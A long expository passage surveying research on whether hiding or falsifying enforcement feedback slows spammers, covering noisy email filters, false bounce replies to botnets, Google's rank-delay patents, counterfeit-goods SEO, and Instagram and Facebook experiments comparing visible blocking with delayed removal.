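Lowd and Meek doubted that inconsistent answers would help, since a spammer can average out the errors. In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) tested inconsistent answers on 265 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each participant up to two spam or phishing emails to rewrite so that they would get past a naive Bayes filter while staying close to the originals.

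Each participant had 20 attempts per email, with the first five as practice. After each attempt, they saw whether the filter had blocked it and, if not, a score for how close it was to the original. They earned $1 to $5 per email, depending on their best score. The filter answered consistently in about half the results, judging by the averages, and flipped each verdict with a probability of 10% in the rest. The researchers did not tell participants at the start whether the filter was noisy.

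Participants averaged 26.87 on a scale from 10 to 100 against the consistent filter and 20.29 against the noisy one. The consistent filter blocked 77% of attempts, and the noisy one blocked 82%.

The five-point gap probably understates the effect. Without noise, the filter would have blocked most attempts, so random flips turn more blocks into passes than passes into blocks. If the two groups had written equally good disguises, the noisy filter would have blocked only about 72% of them. Assuming that the 82% counts verdicts after the flips, the noisy filter would have blocked about 90% of its group's attempts without the noise. About 10% would then have beaten the filter itself, compared with 23% for the consistent filter.

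Each false verdict also multiplied participants' odds of failing on later attempts by about 1.5, and a false verdict on the previous attempt multiplied them by more than 20. Most of the false verdicts must have been passes for messages that should have been blocked, so participants probably kept building on disguises that had never worked.

Feedback also affected how hard people tried. Participants spent more time on their next attempt after their score went up, and less after a run of blocked messages. If spammers behave the same way, repeated failure could discourage some of them, but professionals who depend on the income may be more persistent than participants earning a few dollars.

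The larger difficulty with applying this to spammers is that a botnet can repeat each test many times, whereas twenty tries leave little room for repetition. Ke and colleagues recommend only a small amount of noise because it also makes the filter less accurate. A provider that falsifies only the reply to the sender avoids this loss of accuracy.

### Telling botnets that nobody lives here

Stringhini and colleagues tested false replies on working botnets from 18 June to 30 August 2011. They ran 32 samples of spam-sending malware from the Cutwail, Lethic, Grum and Bagle botnet families on computers they controlled. They redirected all outgoing mail to their own server, which replied to every delivery attempt with an error saying that the recipient did not exist.

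The researchers chose to tell bots falsely that addresses didn't exist because the effect could be permanent, whereas a false blacklisting would stop a bot from sending for only hours or days. Spammers who ignore replies about missing addresses also lose, because their lists fill up with addresses that really don't exist.

The bots tried to mail 3,632 addresses in the researchers' spamtrap, a set of honeypot addresses. The mail came from 29 campaigns, which the researchers told apart by the pattern of the links. The rest of each botnet was still sending mail in the outside world, so the researchers could watch the spamtrap to see whether the same campaigns mailed those addresses again.

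Five campaigns sent nothing more to the addresses after the false reply. To judge whether this was chance, the researchers compared the number of messages each campaign had sent to the addresses with the share of its run that came after the reply. For example, if a campaign had sent ten messages at random times and half its run came after the reply, all ten would have arrived before the reply only about once in 1,000 cases. By this method, the confidence that the operator had removed the addresses was above 0.99 for three campaigns. The other two had sent too few messages to judge.

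Those three campaigns sent 550,776 of the 2,864,474 messages that the whole spamtrap received from the 29 campaigns, or 19%. This figure is an estimate of the mail that false replies might stop if a server gave them for every address, not a measured fall in spam.

The other 24 campaigns sent to the same addresses again. Some operators may have ignored the false replies. Others may have received contradictory replies, because only the laboratory's bots got the false one, while bots elsewhere could still deliver mail to the same addresses. A provider that sent the false reply to every bot would avoid this problem, so the experiment may have understated the effect. It may also have overstated it, because the calculation assumes that a campaign keeps returning to its addresses at random. A campaign that goes through its list only once would also stop sending to them, whatever the server replied.

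Stringhini and colleagues call the results preliminary. They expect spammers to look for servers that give false replies, for instance by noticing that every address at a domain appears not to exist, and then to ignore those replies. To avoid detection, a server would have to mix true replies with false ones, which would leave more valid addresses on the spammer's list.

The server must also recognise a bot before giving it false feedback. Stringhini and colleagues proposed identifying bots by small differences in how mail programs follow the delivery protocol. On 621,919 messages to their department, 99.3% of the messages it flagged were spam according to other tests, but the method missed 21% of spam, much of it from ordinary mail servers. Mistakes would harm honest senders. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* requires senders to stop writing to an address after repeated permanent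 refusals. If the server mistook a newsletter's sender for a bot, the newsletter would therefore drop a real subscriber, who would not find out why it had stopped coming.

### What providers now tell senders

In his 2004 talk, Graham-Cumming listed "No feedback to spammers" among the things to ask of a filter. Large providers now give bulk senders a lot of feedback. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* covers anyone who sends around 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. They have to prove that their mail comes from the domain it names by publishing a list of permitted machines (SPF), signing each message cryptographically (DKIM) and publishing a policy for mail that fails these checks (DMARC).

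Gmail has a separate code for each of these failures, in addition to its errors for reputation and content. For example, a temporary refusal with the code 4.7.27 means the SPF check failed, and 4.7.30 means the DKIM check failed. In November 2025 Google began refusing more of the mail that breaks its rules. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) notes that the rules had not changed. A Google dashboard also shows senders whether they comply and what share of their messages recipients report as spam, which Google wants below 0.1%.

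Microsoft offers something similar for Outlook.com. Its *Outlook.com Smart Network Data Services* gives senders data on the IP addresses they are responsible for and reports when users mark their messages as junk. Puneeth (2025), in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, announced authentication rules for large senders on 2 April. On 29 April, Microsoft changed the penalty for some mail from the junk folder to outright rejection, to "remove any confusion on why a message was in the junk folder", as quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. Microsoft's policy page still describes the junk folder as the first step and refusal as a later one. For senders whose mail is refused, Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains what went wrong and points them to the bounce message for help in fixing it.

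The providers want honest senders to fix their mail, and a sender whose messages go to the junk folder may never learn that anything is wrong. Much of this feedback also gives spammers little help with wording their messages. A spammer who learns that a message failed the SPF check can set up SPF, but the mail then carries a domain that the provider can identify and penalise. The spammer can, however, replace the domain cheaply.

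Other kinds of feedback are riskier. A spammer could use complaint reports to stop mailing only the people who complain. Truthful replies about missing addresses help spammers clean their lists, as the Cutwail figure suggests. Microsoft forbids "namespace mining", which is checking whether addresses exist without sending them mail, but a spammer has no reason to comply unless Microsoft detects the checking.

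On 22 July 2026 Microsoft removed spam trap counts from its sender dashboard to protect its anti-abuse systems. The counts had shown how many messages from an IP address reached spam traps. A spammer could have used them to find the traps by mailing half of a list, checking the count, and repeatedly splitting whichever half contained traps until only a few addresses were left. Honest senders used the counts to find out that they had acquired a bad list. emailexpert's *Mailbox Providers* calls them one of the few signals of such problems that came from the provider itself.

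## Can a search engine confuse the people who spam it?

A mail server can send a spammer a false reply and still file the message correctly, because the reply and the delivery are separate. A search engine has no separate reply. Spammers check whether a trick worked by running the query from any computer and looking for the page. The engine can mislead them about the page's position only by putting the page in the wrong place for everyone who searches.

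A spammer also learns more from a page's position than from a filter's verdict. A spam filter either blocks a message or lets it through, but a spammer whose page climbs from 40th to 31st place can tell that the last change probably helped, and roughly how much. This is closer to seeing the filter's score, and a linear filter is much easier to copy when its score is visible. The signal is imperfect because competitors change their pages too and the engine revises its formula.

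Search engine optimisation, or SEO, means raising a page's position in the unpaid results. Much of it is harmless, such as giving pages accurate titles. Search spammers stuff pages with repeated keywords, hide text by making it the same colour as the background, or set up link farms, which are groups of sites that link to one another because search engines treat links as a sign of quality.

### A rank that moves late, or the wrong way

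In June 2005 Google applied for a patent on a way to make the ranking misleading. The US patent office granted a later version in August 2012, naming Ross Koningstein as the inventor. Bill Slawski, who wrote about search patents for marketers, explained it that month in *Will Google Use Social Engineering to Fight Search Engine Spam?* (2012). The design adds a "rank transition function", which controls how a page moves from its old rank to its newly earned one. Rank here means a score, where higher is better.

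In an ordinary ranking, a page's score jumps to its new value as soon as the engine recalculates it. In Koningstein's design, the displayed score moves like a weight attached to a spring and a damper. The spring pulls the weight towards its new resting place, harder the further away it is. The damper resists fast movement, so the weight neither jumps nor keeps bouncing. In the standard equation for such a system, the displayed score accelerates by k₁(R − P) − k₂v, where R is the score the page has earned, P is the displayed score, v is the speed at which P is changing, and k₁ and k₂ set the strength of the spring and the damper. In one of the patent's graphs, the score takes about 70 days to settle.

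Suppose a page scores 0.60, and a spammer buys links that raise its earned score to 0.66. With k₁ = 1/144 and k₂ = 1/6, counting time in days, the displayed score covers 98% of the distance in 70 days. It reaches only 0.607 after one week and 0.620 after two. The spammer then stuffs the page with keywords, which the engine counts against it, so the earned score drops to 0.64. A week later the displayed score has still risen, to 0.629, because it is catching up with the gain from the links. The spammer is likely to credit the keywords, which lowered the earned score.

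The patent also covers a function that first moves a page's score in the wrong direction. In another graph, the score of a page that has earned a higher one falls for about 20 days, then recovers and reaches the new level by about day 70. A spammer who sees the fall may undo the change that earned the higher score, and so lose the gain. If the function treats the reversal the same way, the score should rise at first, which would seem to confirm that the change was a mistake. Other versions use plain delays or random movement.

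Besides misleading the spammer, the engine monitors the page for changes while its score is moving. Someone may add more links or keywords when the score is slow to respond and remove them when it falls. Repeated changes that match the artificial movements are evidence that someone is manipulating the page. The engine can make a suspicious page's score swing more widely, or add random noise to it, to provoke a clearer reaction. It can then classify the page, the whole site or the links pointing to it as spam.

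A patient spammer can avoid much of this confusion. A spammer who makes one change and waits 70 days sees its true effect and gives the engine no reaction to observe. That allows only five tests a year on one page, but a spammer with 1,000 similar pages could try a different word on each and have all the results in ten weeks. If the engine picks each page's function at random, the comparison becomes noisier, but the spammer can average over more pages, as with a filter's random errors.

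The design also hurts honest sites, because the engine can't tell at first which changes are honest. A page that has become the best answer to a question might take ten weeks to reach the top, and searchers would see worse pages in the meantime.

Honest owners may also react to a fall in ranking the way spammers do. In *Bouncing in SERPs*, a discussion TheOptimizationIdiot (2013) started on a forum for site owners, one member objected that people have many reasons to edit a site shortly after its ranking changes. TheOptimizationIdiot replied that some patterns are hard to explain innocently, such as a title that grows from "Blue Widgets" into a string of keyword variations and shrinks back once the page drops. This is a fair point about extreme cases, but another member described reacting quickly whenever a page that had been first for years began to slip, though they had never built links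 to it. A search engine would have trouble telling that owner from a spammer.

### A patent is not proof of use

A patent shows that Google worked out a design, but not that Google used it. Matt Cutts, then head of Google's web spam team, made this point in a video covered by Search Engine Watch's *Matt Cutts Tells SEOs to Stop Worrying About Google Search Patents* (2013). One of his two examples was the patent about watching how sites change after an update. But a forum comment quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Cutts Say Search Flux Not Meant To Trick SEOs?* (2013) pointed out that he did not flatly deny that Google used it.

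In *Avoiding Misinformation from Search Related Patents*, Slawski identified Cutts's example as Koningstein's patent. He said outsiders sometimes have almost no way to tell whether a search engine uses a patented process, especially if it affects rankings without leaving a visible trace. Site owners on the forum had seen pages "bounce" for weeks after a change, and some blamed the patent. We can't tell from their reports whether Google uses it, because pages also move when Google updates its index or formula, or when competitors improve.

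TheOptimizationIdiot advised waiting out the bouncing, since further changes seemed to make it worse. Waiting is also the best response to Koningstein's design, and anyone could work that out from the patent. A patent grants exclusive rights in exchange for publishing the method, so Google had to disclose it to everyone, including the spammers it was meant to confuse.

A second Google patent, *Reverse engineering circumvention of spam detection algorithms* (Grundman, 2013), deals with fake business listings, such as a dozen invented addresses that all lead to one company's phone. The search engine gives each listing a spam score between 0 and 1. In Grundman's example, it removes listings that score above 0.95 and demotes those between 0.5 and 0.95. Spammers submit slightly different listings, search for them, and use the order of the results to work out which features cause a demotion and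 how large it is.

Grundman proposes varying the scores slightly before the engine applies the penalties. The patent allows larger shifts near the two thresholds, which push borderline listings into the demoted group from both sides and make the exact cut-offs harder to find. He expects legitimate listings to keep their positions, but this can be true only of those scoring well below 0.5, since an honest listing that scores 0.48 might be demoted.

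Repeating the test many times would average out the noise, but Grundman's system makes this slow. It may rebuild its index only every few weeks, and it merges near-identical listings, so a spammer can't speed up the test by submitting 20 copies. This patent also doesn't show whether Google used the method.

### What happened to sellers of counterfeit handbags

The best evidence on how search spammers respond to enforcement is about measures that Google and luxury brands actually used. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) tracked shops selling counterfeit goods from November 2013 to July 2014. They studied 16 markets, most of them for a single brand, such as Louis Vuitton, and a few for a broader category, such as sunglasses. Every day they ran 100 Google searches per market and checked the top 100 results for each.

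The sellers relied on doorway pages, which rank well and send visitors on to a shop. They often put these pages on websites they had hacked. Many used cloaking, showing the search engine's crawler (the program that collects pages) something different from what visitors see. A newer method gave both the same page but covered it with the shop in a full-screen window, which the crawler would see only if it ran the page's code as a browser does. The spammers were therefore withholding feedback from Google, too.

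Wang and colleagues found 2.7 million search results that led to 7,484 counterfeit shops through 27,000 doorway sites. In the five worst-affected markets, these results at some point made up 31% to 42% of the top 100. A classifier trained on hand-labelled pages attributed 58% of these results to 52 campaigns.

To estimate sales, the researchers placed test orders without paying. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so if a shop issued number 500 one week and 570 the next, other customers had started at most 69 orders in between. This overstates sales, because some customers give up before paying, but it shows when business rises or falls.

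| Measure | Reach | Time until it took effect | What the seller could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion in the ranking | strong against one large campaign | not measured | lower positions and fewer visitors |
| "This site may be hacked" label | 2.5% of bad results | 13 to 32 days on average | the label itself |
| Seizure of the shop's domain | 3.9% of shops | 48 to 68 days on average | a legal notice in place of the shop |

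Demotion seems to have done the most damage. In mid-December 2013 a campaign the researchers call KEY lost most of its places in the top 100, and half of those that remained carried the warning label. Its orders slowed soon afterwards, and its shops then stopped processing purchases. The researchers could not tell whether Google's demotion, the labels or a decision by the sellers caused the drop. Another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top ten for most of March 2014, but it had hundreds in the top 100 and its orders held steady, so pushing spam off the first page was not always enough to reduce orders.

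The labels had less effect. Google put them only on a site's main address, although the sellers often used pages deeper inside the site. Labelling those pages too would have covered about 49% more results. Searchers could also click through without a further warning. Hiding the labels would have defeated their purpose, which was to warn searchers and alert the owners of hacked sites to the problem.

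Brands seized domains through the courts, often hundreds or thousands at a time. After one seizure, orders at a shop selling fake Abercrombie clothes in Britain slowed at once but did not stop, because the campaign's doorways led to a new domain within 24 hours. Of the 290 seized shops the researchers observed, 187 reappeared under new domains, on average within 7 days for the shops seized by one law firm and 15 days for the other. Sellers kept spare domains ready, and a shop selling fake Chanel bags had already moved to its second domain when the first was seized on 11 July 2014.

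All three measures were visible to the sellers, so the study can't show how much longer a hidden one would have lasted. It does show a limit on secrecy. Sellers who lost a domain didn't need to know how the brand had found it, because they could replace it for a few dollars, while a seizure cost 50 to 100 times as much. Hiding the reason for a block helps most when the attacker has to work out what to change.

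Google also could not easily have hidden a demotion from the sellers. The fake Chanel shop's visitor statistics listed 174 doorway sites that had sent it traffic, and the researchers had seen only 83 of these in their searches. If a doorway fell in the ranking, the sellers could see in those statistics that it had stopped sending visitors, even if they never checked Google.

The study also offers evidence on whether Google slowed its rankings as Koningstein proposed. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which spammers got a new domain ranking well within 24 hours. They also found that a campaign's peak, the shortest period containing at least 60% of its bad results, lasted 51 days on average. A 70-day delay applied to every page would have made such quick success difficult, but Google might still have used one on selected pages.

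### Gains that faded between updates

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, followed a milder kind of spam for about a year. They ran 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They first ran the searches in August 2022, then repeated them roughly every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Many of the pages they found earn a commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. These affiliate links are legitimate, but they reward people for producing worthless reviews in bulk.

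Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Sites that the researchers classed as spam often vanished right after an update, or within the two weeks it usually takes to spread. To follow the most link-heavy pages, the researchers tracked the number of affiliate links that only 5% of pages exceeded. In Google's results, this number fell sharply after the September 2022 update and fell again after the February and April 2023 updates, but it rose gradually between updates. Bevendorff and colleagues call the effect of the updates "noticeable, yet mostly short-lived", although Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the start.

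This pattern fits an adversarial cycle in which spammers notice an update and work around it, but the figures don't show why spam recovered. Old sites may have adapted, new ones may have replaced them, or Google may have relaxed its penalties. Some of the persistent sites disappeared only temporarily, which suggests that replacement doesn't fully explain the recovery.

The change was larger on Bing, where the count of affiliate links on the heaviest pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though from a much worse starting point. Bing was less open than Google about its updates, so the researchers could not tell whether it had cracked down or had benefited indirectly when Google's changes eliminated spam sites. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly support secrecy.

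Later evidence is more limited. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that SISTRIX, which tracks websites' visibility in search, found that an earlier Google spam update pushed down spammy domains without broadly changing the rankings. This finding covers the immediate loss but not whether the domains recovered.

### What Google tells site owners now

A site owner learns more when a person penalizes the site than when a program does. According to Google's spam policies, automated systems find violations, and staff review sites as needed and can impose a "manual action". Google notifies the owner of a manual action in Search Console, its tool for site owners, and the owner can ask Google to reconsider. When an automated system lowers a site's ranking, the owner has to infer it. Google advises owners who see a change after a spam update to check whether they are following its policies.

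An owner who corrects something also has to wait for the result. Google says on its page about spam updates that a site may improve if automated systems learn "over a period of months" that it complies with its spam policies. This delay resembles the slow response in Koningstein's patent, but Google discloses it and doesn't present it as a way to confuse anyone. A spammer who tests one correction at a time gets few results a year, and so does an honest owner trying to find the fault.

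Google hides more about links. In December 2022 it announced that SpamBrain, its AI spam-detection system, could identify both sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on. Google (2022) said it would "neutralize" such links, removing any credit they had passed. The announcement did not list the links, and an owner can't regain the credit by removing them. A spammer whose page falls may guess that some links have stopped counting, but not which ones. Someone who buys links that Google already ignores sees only that the page fails to rise, and may blame the competition or wait longer. Ignoring these links keeps the ranking accurate while giving the buyer little to learn from.

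Google publishes the dates of its spam updates. The figures below come from its status dashboard and, for September 2026, from Rijo (2026), *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*.

| Spam update | Start | Length of rollout |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 August | 26 days 15 hours |
| March 2026 | 24 March | 19 hours 30 minutes |
| June 2026 | 24 June | 2 days 1 hour |
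| August 2026 | 18 August | "a few days", as forecast by Google |
| September 2026 | late September | 13 days 16 hours |

A spammer who knows when an update happened can compare traffic before and after it. This is easy for the March 2026 update, for which Search Engine Journal advised site owners to check their data for 24 and 25 March. It is much harder for the August 2025 update, whose four-week rollout ended on 22 September, according to Google's *August 2025 spam update* (2025). A site whose traffic fell during those weeks might have lost it because of the update, its own edits or a rival's. Nothing suggests that Google prolonged the rollout to create this uncertainty.

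Google also announces the dates of its spam updates without saying which tricks they target. In August 2026 it announced "a normal spam update" for all languages and locations, as quoted in PPC Land's *Google's third spam update of 2026 hits every language and region* (2026). Some of the updates in Bevendorff and colleagues' study had names that indicated what they covered, such as "product reviews update". Those updates changed the ranking more generally, so the difference doesn't show that Google has become more secretive about spam. But a spammer hit in 2026 could find out only roughly when the update happened, not which trick had failed.

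A recent change lets some site owners compare their rankings with and without a penalty. Google penalises sections of trusted websites that publish other companies' material to exploit the site's good ranking. On 28 August 2026 it announced that, from 30 August, manual actions of this kind would no longer affect results for searchers in the European Economic Area. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* linked the change to EU concerns about the demotion of news publishers.

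Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), owners still get a notice, and searchers outside Europe still see the penalised ranking. Owners can therefore run the same search from France and from the United States to estimate roughly how much the penalty lowers their ranking, much as an attacker can compare accounts inside and outside a holdout group. The comparison adds little about the cause, because the notice already names the policy. It may also become less exact, since Google says it may rank the affected section separately from the rest of the site in Europe over time.

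## What happened when platforms tested delay against blocking?

The sellers of counterfeit goods could see every measure that Wang and colleagues tracked. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 experiment on Instagram that compared a visible measure with one that was harder to notice. The experiment targeted companies that sold automated likes and follows. For some of the companies' customers, Instagram blocked the automated actions immediately. For others, it let the follows go through and removed them a day later. The companies adapted quickly when Instagram blocked follows but did not respond when it removed them later.

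### The companies selling followers

Advertisers may pay people with large followings thousands of dollars for a post, so some Instagram users buy followers. A seller can create fake accounts to follow the customer, but Instagram catches these fairly easily. The five companies in the study instead had customers hand over their Instagram passwords, then ran the customers' own accounts by imitating the requests that Instagram's phone app sends.

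Three of the companies (Instalex, Instazood and Boostgram) made the customer's account follow strangers or like their posts, in the hope that some would do the same in return. To find out how often this worked, the researchers signed up more than 150 decoy accounts. Between 10% and 16% of follows brought a follow back. Likes brought a like back 1.5% to 3.9% of the time, and a new follower less than 2% of the time.

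The other two, Hublaagram and Followersgratis, ran what the researchers call collusion networks, in which customers' accounts like and follow one another. The researchers left Followersgratis out of the experiment because Instagram's defences already limited it. They also treated Instalex and Instazood as one service because both were franchises of the same parent company and their traffic could not be told apart.

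| Service | Source of likes and follows | Customers in 90 days | Estimated monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalex and Instazood | strangers who return the favour | 121,661 | $195,000 to $224,000 |
| Boostgram | strangers who return the favour | 11,959 | $299,000 |
| Hublaagram | other customers | 1,008,127 | $881,000 to $901,000 |

More than two thirds of each service's revenue came from repeat customers. These companies therefore had a lot to lose if their product stopped working, and they had the money to fix it.

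### Which actions Instagram acted on

Instagram could identify the customers' accounts but didn't want to close them, since their owners also used them normally. DeKoven and colleagues also decided not to trigger enforcement with the signals that identified the customers. They expected the services to try to evade whatever triggered enforcement, and they needed those signals to keep monitoring the services. Freeman's rule about metrics calls for the same separation of detection from measurement.

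The trigger was a daily limit on likes or follows per account. It applied only to traffic from the few networks that the services used. (A network here means an autonomous system, a group of IP addresses under one operator, such as a hosting company.) On networks that ordinary people also used, the researchers set the limit at the 99th percentile of daily activity among accounts unconnected to the services, so at most 1% of those accounts would exceed it on a given day. On networks that carried only the services' traffic, there were no ordinary users to protect, so they set it at the 25th percentile.

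Instagram left everything below the limit alone. If the limit was 50 follows and a service tried to make 200 from one account, only the last 150 were eligible for enforcement. The researchers fixed the limits at the start of each test so a service could not shift them by changing its behaviour. They received only a handful of complaints from honest users and handled them manually.

Instagram then either blocked the actions above the limit immediately, so they never reached anyone, or let a follow succeed and removed it one day later. The researchers could not apply delayed removal to likes, so they could compare delay with blocking only for follows.

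### Six weeks with both treatments

In a six-week test, DeKoven and colleagues divided Instagram accounts into ten equal groups by a fixed rule. Instagram blocked one group's excess actions, removed another group's excess follows after a day, and left one group alone as a control. At most a fifth of each service's customers were therefore subject to enforcement.

All the services reacted to blocked follows in much the same way. Boostgram, which the researchers present as typical, immediately cut follows from blocked accounts to below the limit, then kept probing the limit. The reaction was so fast and regular that it appeared to be automated. The researchers also found publicly available code for one service that included a routine for detecting blocks.

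This limit was very easy to learn, because an account could follow people until Instagram refused and then count the follows that went through. The service could learn the number it needed from a single refusal, whereas the spammer in the 1,000-word example needed 143 queries to find three useful words.

None of the services reacted to delayed removal. Their software kept making follows at the usual rate, and Instagram removed the excess a day later.

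Open blocking did not always prompt a quick reaction. Instagram blocked excess likes as openly as excess follows, but only Hublaagram reacted during the six weeks, and it took about three weeks. DeKoven and colleagues suggest that Hublaagram reacted because likes were its main source of income, and that it may first have had to write code to detect blocked likes. Its customers paid $20 to $70 a month to get likes on every photo.

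Boostgram did not react to blocked likes, although likes made up 64% of its actions. Likes rarely brought its customers new followers, so losing some of them probably did little damage to the product. Attackers therefore need a reason to adapt as well as a block they can see. When a service doesn't react to delayed removal, it could be because it hasn't noticed the removals or because they did it little harm.

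### Two weeks covering 90% of customers

The researchers suspected that a treatment covering only a tenth of customers might have been too small for the services to notice, so they ran another two-week test on nine of the ten groups, keeping the same control group. For about the first week, Instagram removed excess follows after a day. It then switched to blocking them.

Boostgram again did nothing while Instagram was removing the follows, even though the removals now affected nearly all its customers. After Instagram switched to blocking, Boostgram cut its follows back to the limit. The limit and the customers stayed the same, so Boostgram's different response is hard to explain except by the change in the timing and visibility of enforcement.

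This test also addresses a weakness of the six-week test, in which Instagram blocked follows for some of each service's customers and removed them later for others. The services' staff might have overlooked the delayed removals because they were busy dealing with the more obvious blocking. During the delay week, Instagram did not block any follows above the limit, so staff did not have that distraction.

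However, a week gave customers little time to notice a problem. Boostgram sold its service in 30-day blocks for $99, so a customer disappointed during the delay week might not have had to decide whether to renew until after the test. The six-week test was long enough to include that decision, but it covered so few customers that the service might have put a few extra cancellations down to chance.

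### The months that followed

Instagram left the enforcement in place for several more months, blocking likes and removing follows after a day. The results were different for each.

All the services, including those that had ignored the blocks at first, eventually moved their likes to other networks. One used a large set of proxies, machines that relay traffic so that it appears to come from many different addresses. Instagram's limits applied only to the original networks, so they no longer affected the likes. DeKoven and colleagues conclude that blocking works in the short term but makes it hard to recover the cost of building an accurate detector, because attackers soon make the detector useless.

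Instalex and Instazood eventually moved their follows back to the original network, where Instagram was still removing excess follows a day after they were made. They probably would not have returned if they had known about the removals and cared about them.

Hublaagram, the largest of the services, listed everything as "out of stock" after a few months and stopped taking payments because it could not keep producing likes that Instagram didn't block. DeKoven and colleagues recommend delayed removal as the better long-term strategy, but the only service they report leaving the market did so under visible blocking. Delay kept the services from learning, so Instagram's detector stayed useful, while blocking hurt Hublaagram's income and seems to have driven it out. One service's exit is weak evidence, though, and Hublaagram was unusually exposed because nearly all of its monthly revenue came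 from likes.

### Did the services fail to notice, or not mind?

DeKoven and colleagues say that the services were "apparently unaware" of the removals. But for services that rely on strangers returning the favour, a follow has most of its effect in the first day, because Instagram notifies the stranger in real time and the stranger then decides whether to follow back. After that, the customer may want the original follow gone, because an account that follows thousands of people looks less impressive. All the reciprocity services offered to undo follows automatically. Unfollows made up 25% of the actions by Instalex and Instazood and 17% of Boostgram's. When Instagram removed the follows a day later, it did something many of these customers had asked for.

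To illustrate how much of the product remains, suppose a service makes 200 follows a day from one customer's account, the limit is 50, and the customer stays for six weeks.

| | Follows left after six weeks | Strangers notified |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| Blocking | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Removal after a day | about 2,250 | 8,400 |

Delayed removal leaves nearly the same number of follows as blocking, but it lets the automation service disturb 6,300 more people with notifications. The two therefore do not have quite the same ultimate benefit for Instagram, although DeKoven and colleagues say they do because both cut follows to the limit. If those 6,300 people respond within the day at the rates the decoy accounts recorded, the customer also gains about 650 to 1,000 extra followers. Delayed removal deleted the automated follows, but DeKoven and colleagues do not report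 that it deleted the follows people gave in return.

Hublaagram is a better test of whether a service would notice, because its customers wanted the follows themselves and would have seen their follower counts drop. But Hublaagram gave follows away and charged for likes, so it too had little money at stake. The researchers could not test delayed removal on likes, which its customers were paying for.

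More likely, the services did not notice the delayed removals, at least at first. Their software responded within a day or so when Instagram refused a follow, even at Hublaagram, where follows were free, so it was probably responding to the error without anyone weighing the cost. Delayed removal produces no error. To detect it, a service would have to check a day later whether each follow was still there. This would be easy to program, and a service that had heard of the method could do it for a sample of accounts. The experiment shows that these services did not do so in 2017, but it does not show that delayed removal is hard to detect.

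Customers can also alert a service to an intervention. DeKoven and colleagues monitored customers' complaints to the services and found that some interventions provoked "highly voluble complaints". They argue that delayed removal is less likely to provoke complaints, and that complaints push the services to adapt. The services had more than a million customers between them, each watching their own follower count. If enough of them noticed that followers disappeared after a day, the services would find out without running their own tests.

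The small number of attackers also limits the findings. The experiment involved very many accounts, but only three operations decided how to adapt, and two of them had the same business model. Having many accounts makes the measurement of each operation's behaviour precise, but it doesn't make a fourth company, or a different kind of spammer, more likely to behave the same way.

### Visible limits on Facebook's like networks

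*Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* (Farooqi, Zaffar and colleagues, 2017), a slightly earlier study, also tested enforcement on working services, in this case Facebook networks whose members traded likes. However, it compared only measures visible to the networks' operators. According to CBS News, the researchers told Facebook about their findings in May 2016 and worked with it on countermeasures.

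These networks used access tokens instead of passwords. When someone lets an outside app use their Facebook account, Facebook issues a token, a string of characters that the app presents with each request. Some popular apps had weak security settings, which let the networks collect members' tokens and use them to like other members' posts. Geoffrey Voelker, who also worked on the Instagram experiment, reports in *Fake 'Likes' and Targeting Collusion Networks* that more than a million Facebook users took part and that more than half of the top 100 outside apps were vulnerable.

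Facebook faced the same constraint as Instagram. It knew which accounts and apps were involved but could not shut them down, because the accounts belonged to real people and the apps had millions of legitimate users. The researchers therefore tried a series of measures against the tokens, from limiting each token's daily actions to cancelling all newly identified tokens every day, but the networks found a way around all of these measures.

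They then tried limiting likes by the IP addresses of the sending machines and, more broadly, by the autonomous systems those addresses belonged to. Voelker reports that this undermined nearly all of the networks' activity.

The failed measures probably differed from the successful ones in how easily the networks could replace what they lost. Secrecy can't explain the difference, because the networks could see that a token had stopped working and presumably also that their machines' requests were failing. A network with many thousands of members can replace a cancelled token with another member's, and members have good reason to supply a new one. It can't replace its servers and hosting company so easily. Similarly, the phishers on Facebook found it much easier to change their wording than their source addresses.

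The Instagram experiment also applied its limits according to the networks the services used, and in that case the services did move to new ones. Blocking by network therefore works for longer when new addresses cost the attacker more, and a service with enough revenue can pay for them. Hublaagram's exit suggests that even then the expense, or the difficulty, may become too great. Neither study shows how long the Facebook measures would have held if the collusion networks had invested as much in proxies as the Instagram service did. Zubair Shafiq, one of the researchers, told CBS News that they had looked only at the top 50 collusion networks and that many more existed, so other operators could also have taken over the customers.

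### A system that keeps changing its response

Researchers at Meta later studied the related problem of how to choose among several kinds of enforcement against scraping, the automated collection of users' data. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts, for each suspicious account and each possible response, how much scraping will follow and how much the response would put off an honest user. It then picks the response with the best trade-off. The system uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns from the results of its past choices and sometimes tries a less certain option to see what happens. It retrains every day.

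On Instagram, the responses included disabling the account, logging it out, sending a code by text message, showing a CAPTCHA and doing nothing. In a two-week test in 2023, half of about 1.1 million suspicious accounts were randomly assigned to the new system. The other half stayed under the old rule, which disabled accounts with a high enough classifier score and left the rest alone. Abuse, measured as the number of scraping requests weighted by how much information about identifiable people each returned, was 59% lower under the new system, and the accounts were active on slightly more days. On Facebook, where the existing rules were more elaborate, the reduction was 4.5%.

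Whoever runs the account can see all these responses except doing nothing. Wilson and colleagues observed scrapers adapting to a visible measure and recorded roughly how long it took, so their results are relevant here. They did not test delayed enforcement or try to conceal detection, for instance by giving scrapers decoy data.

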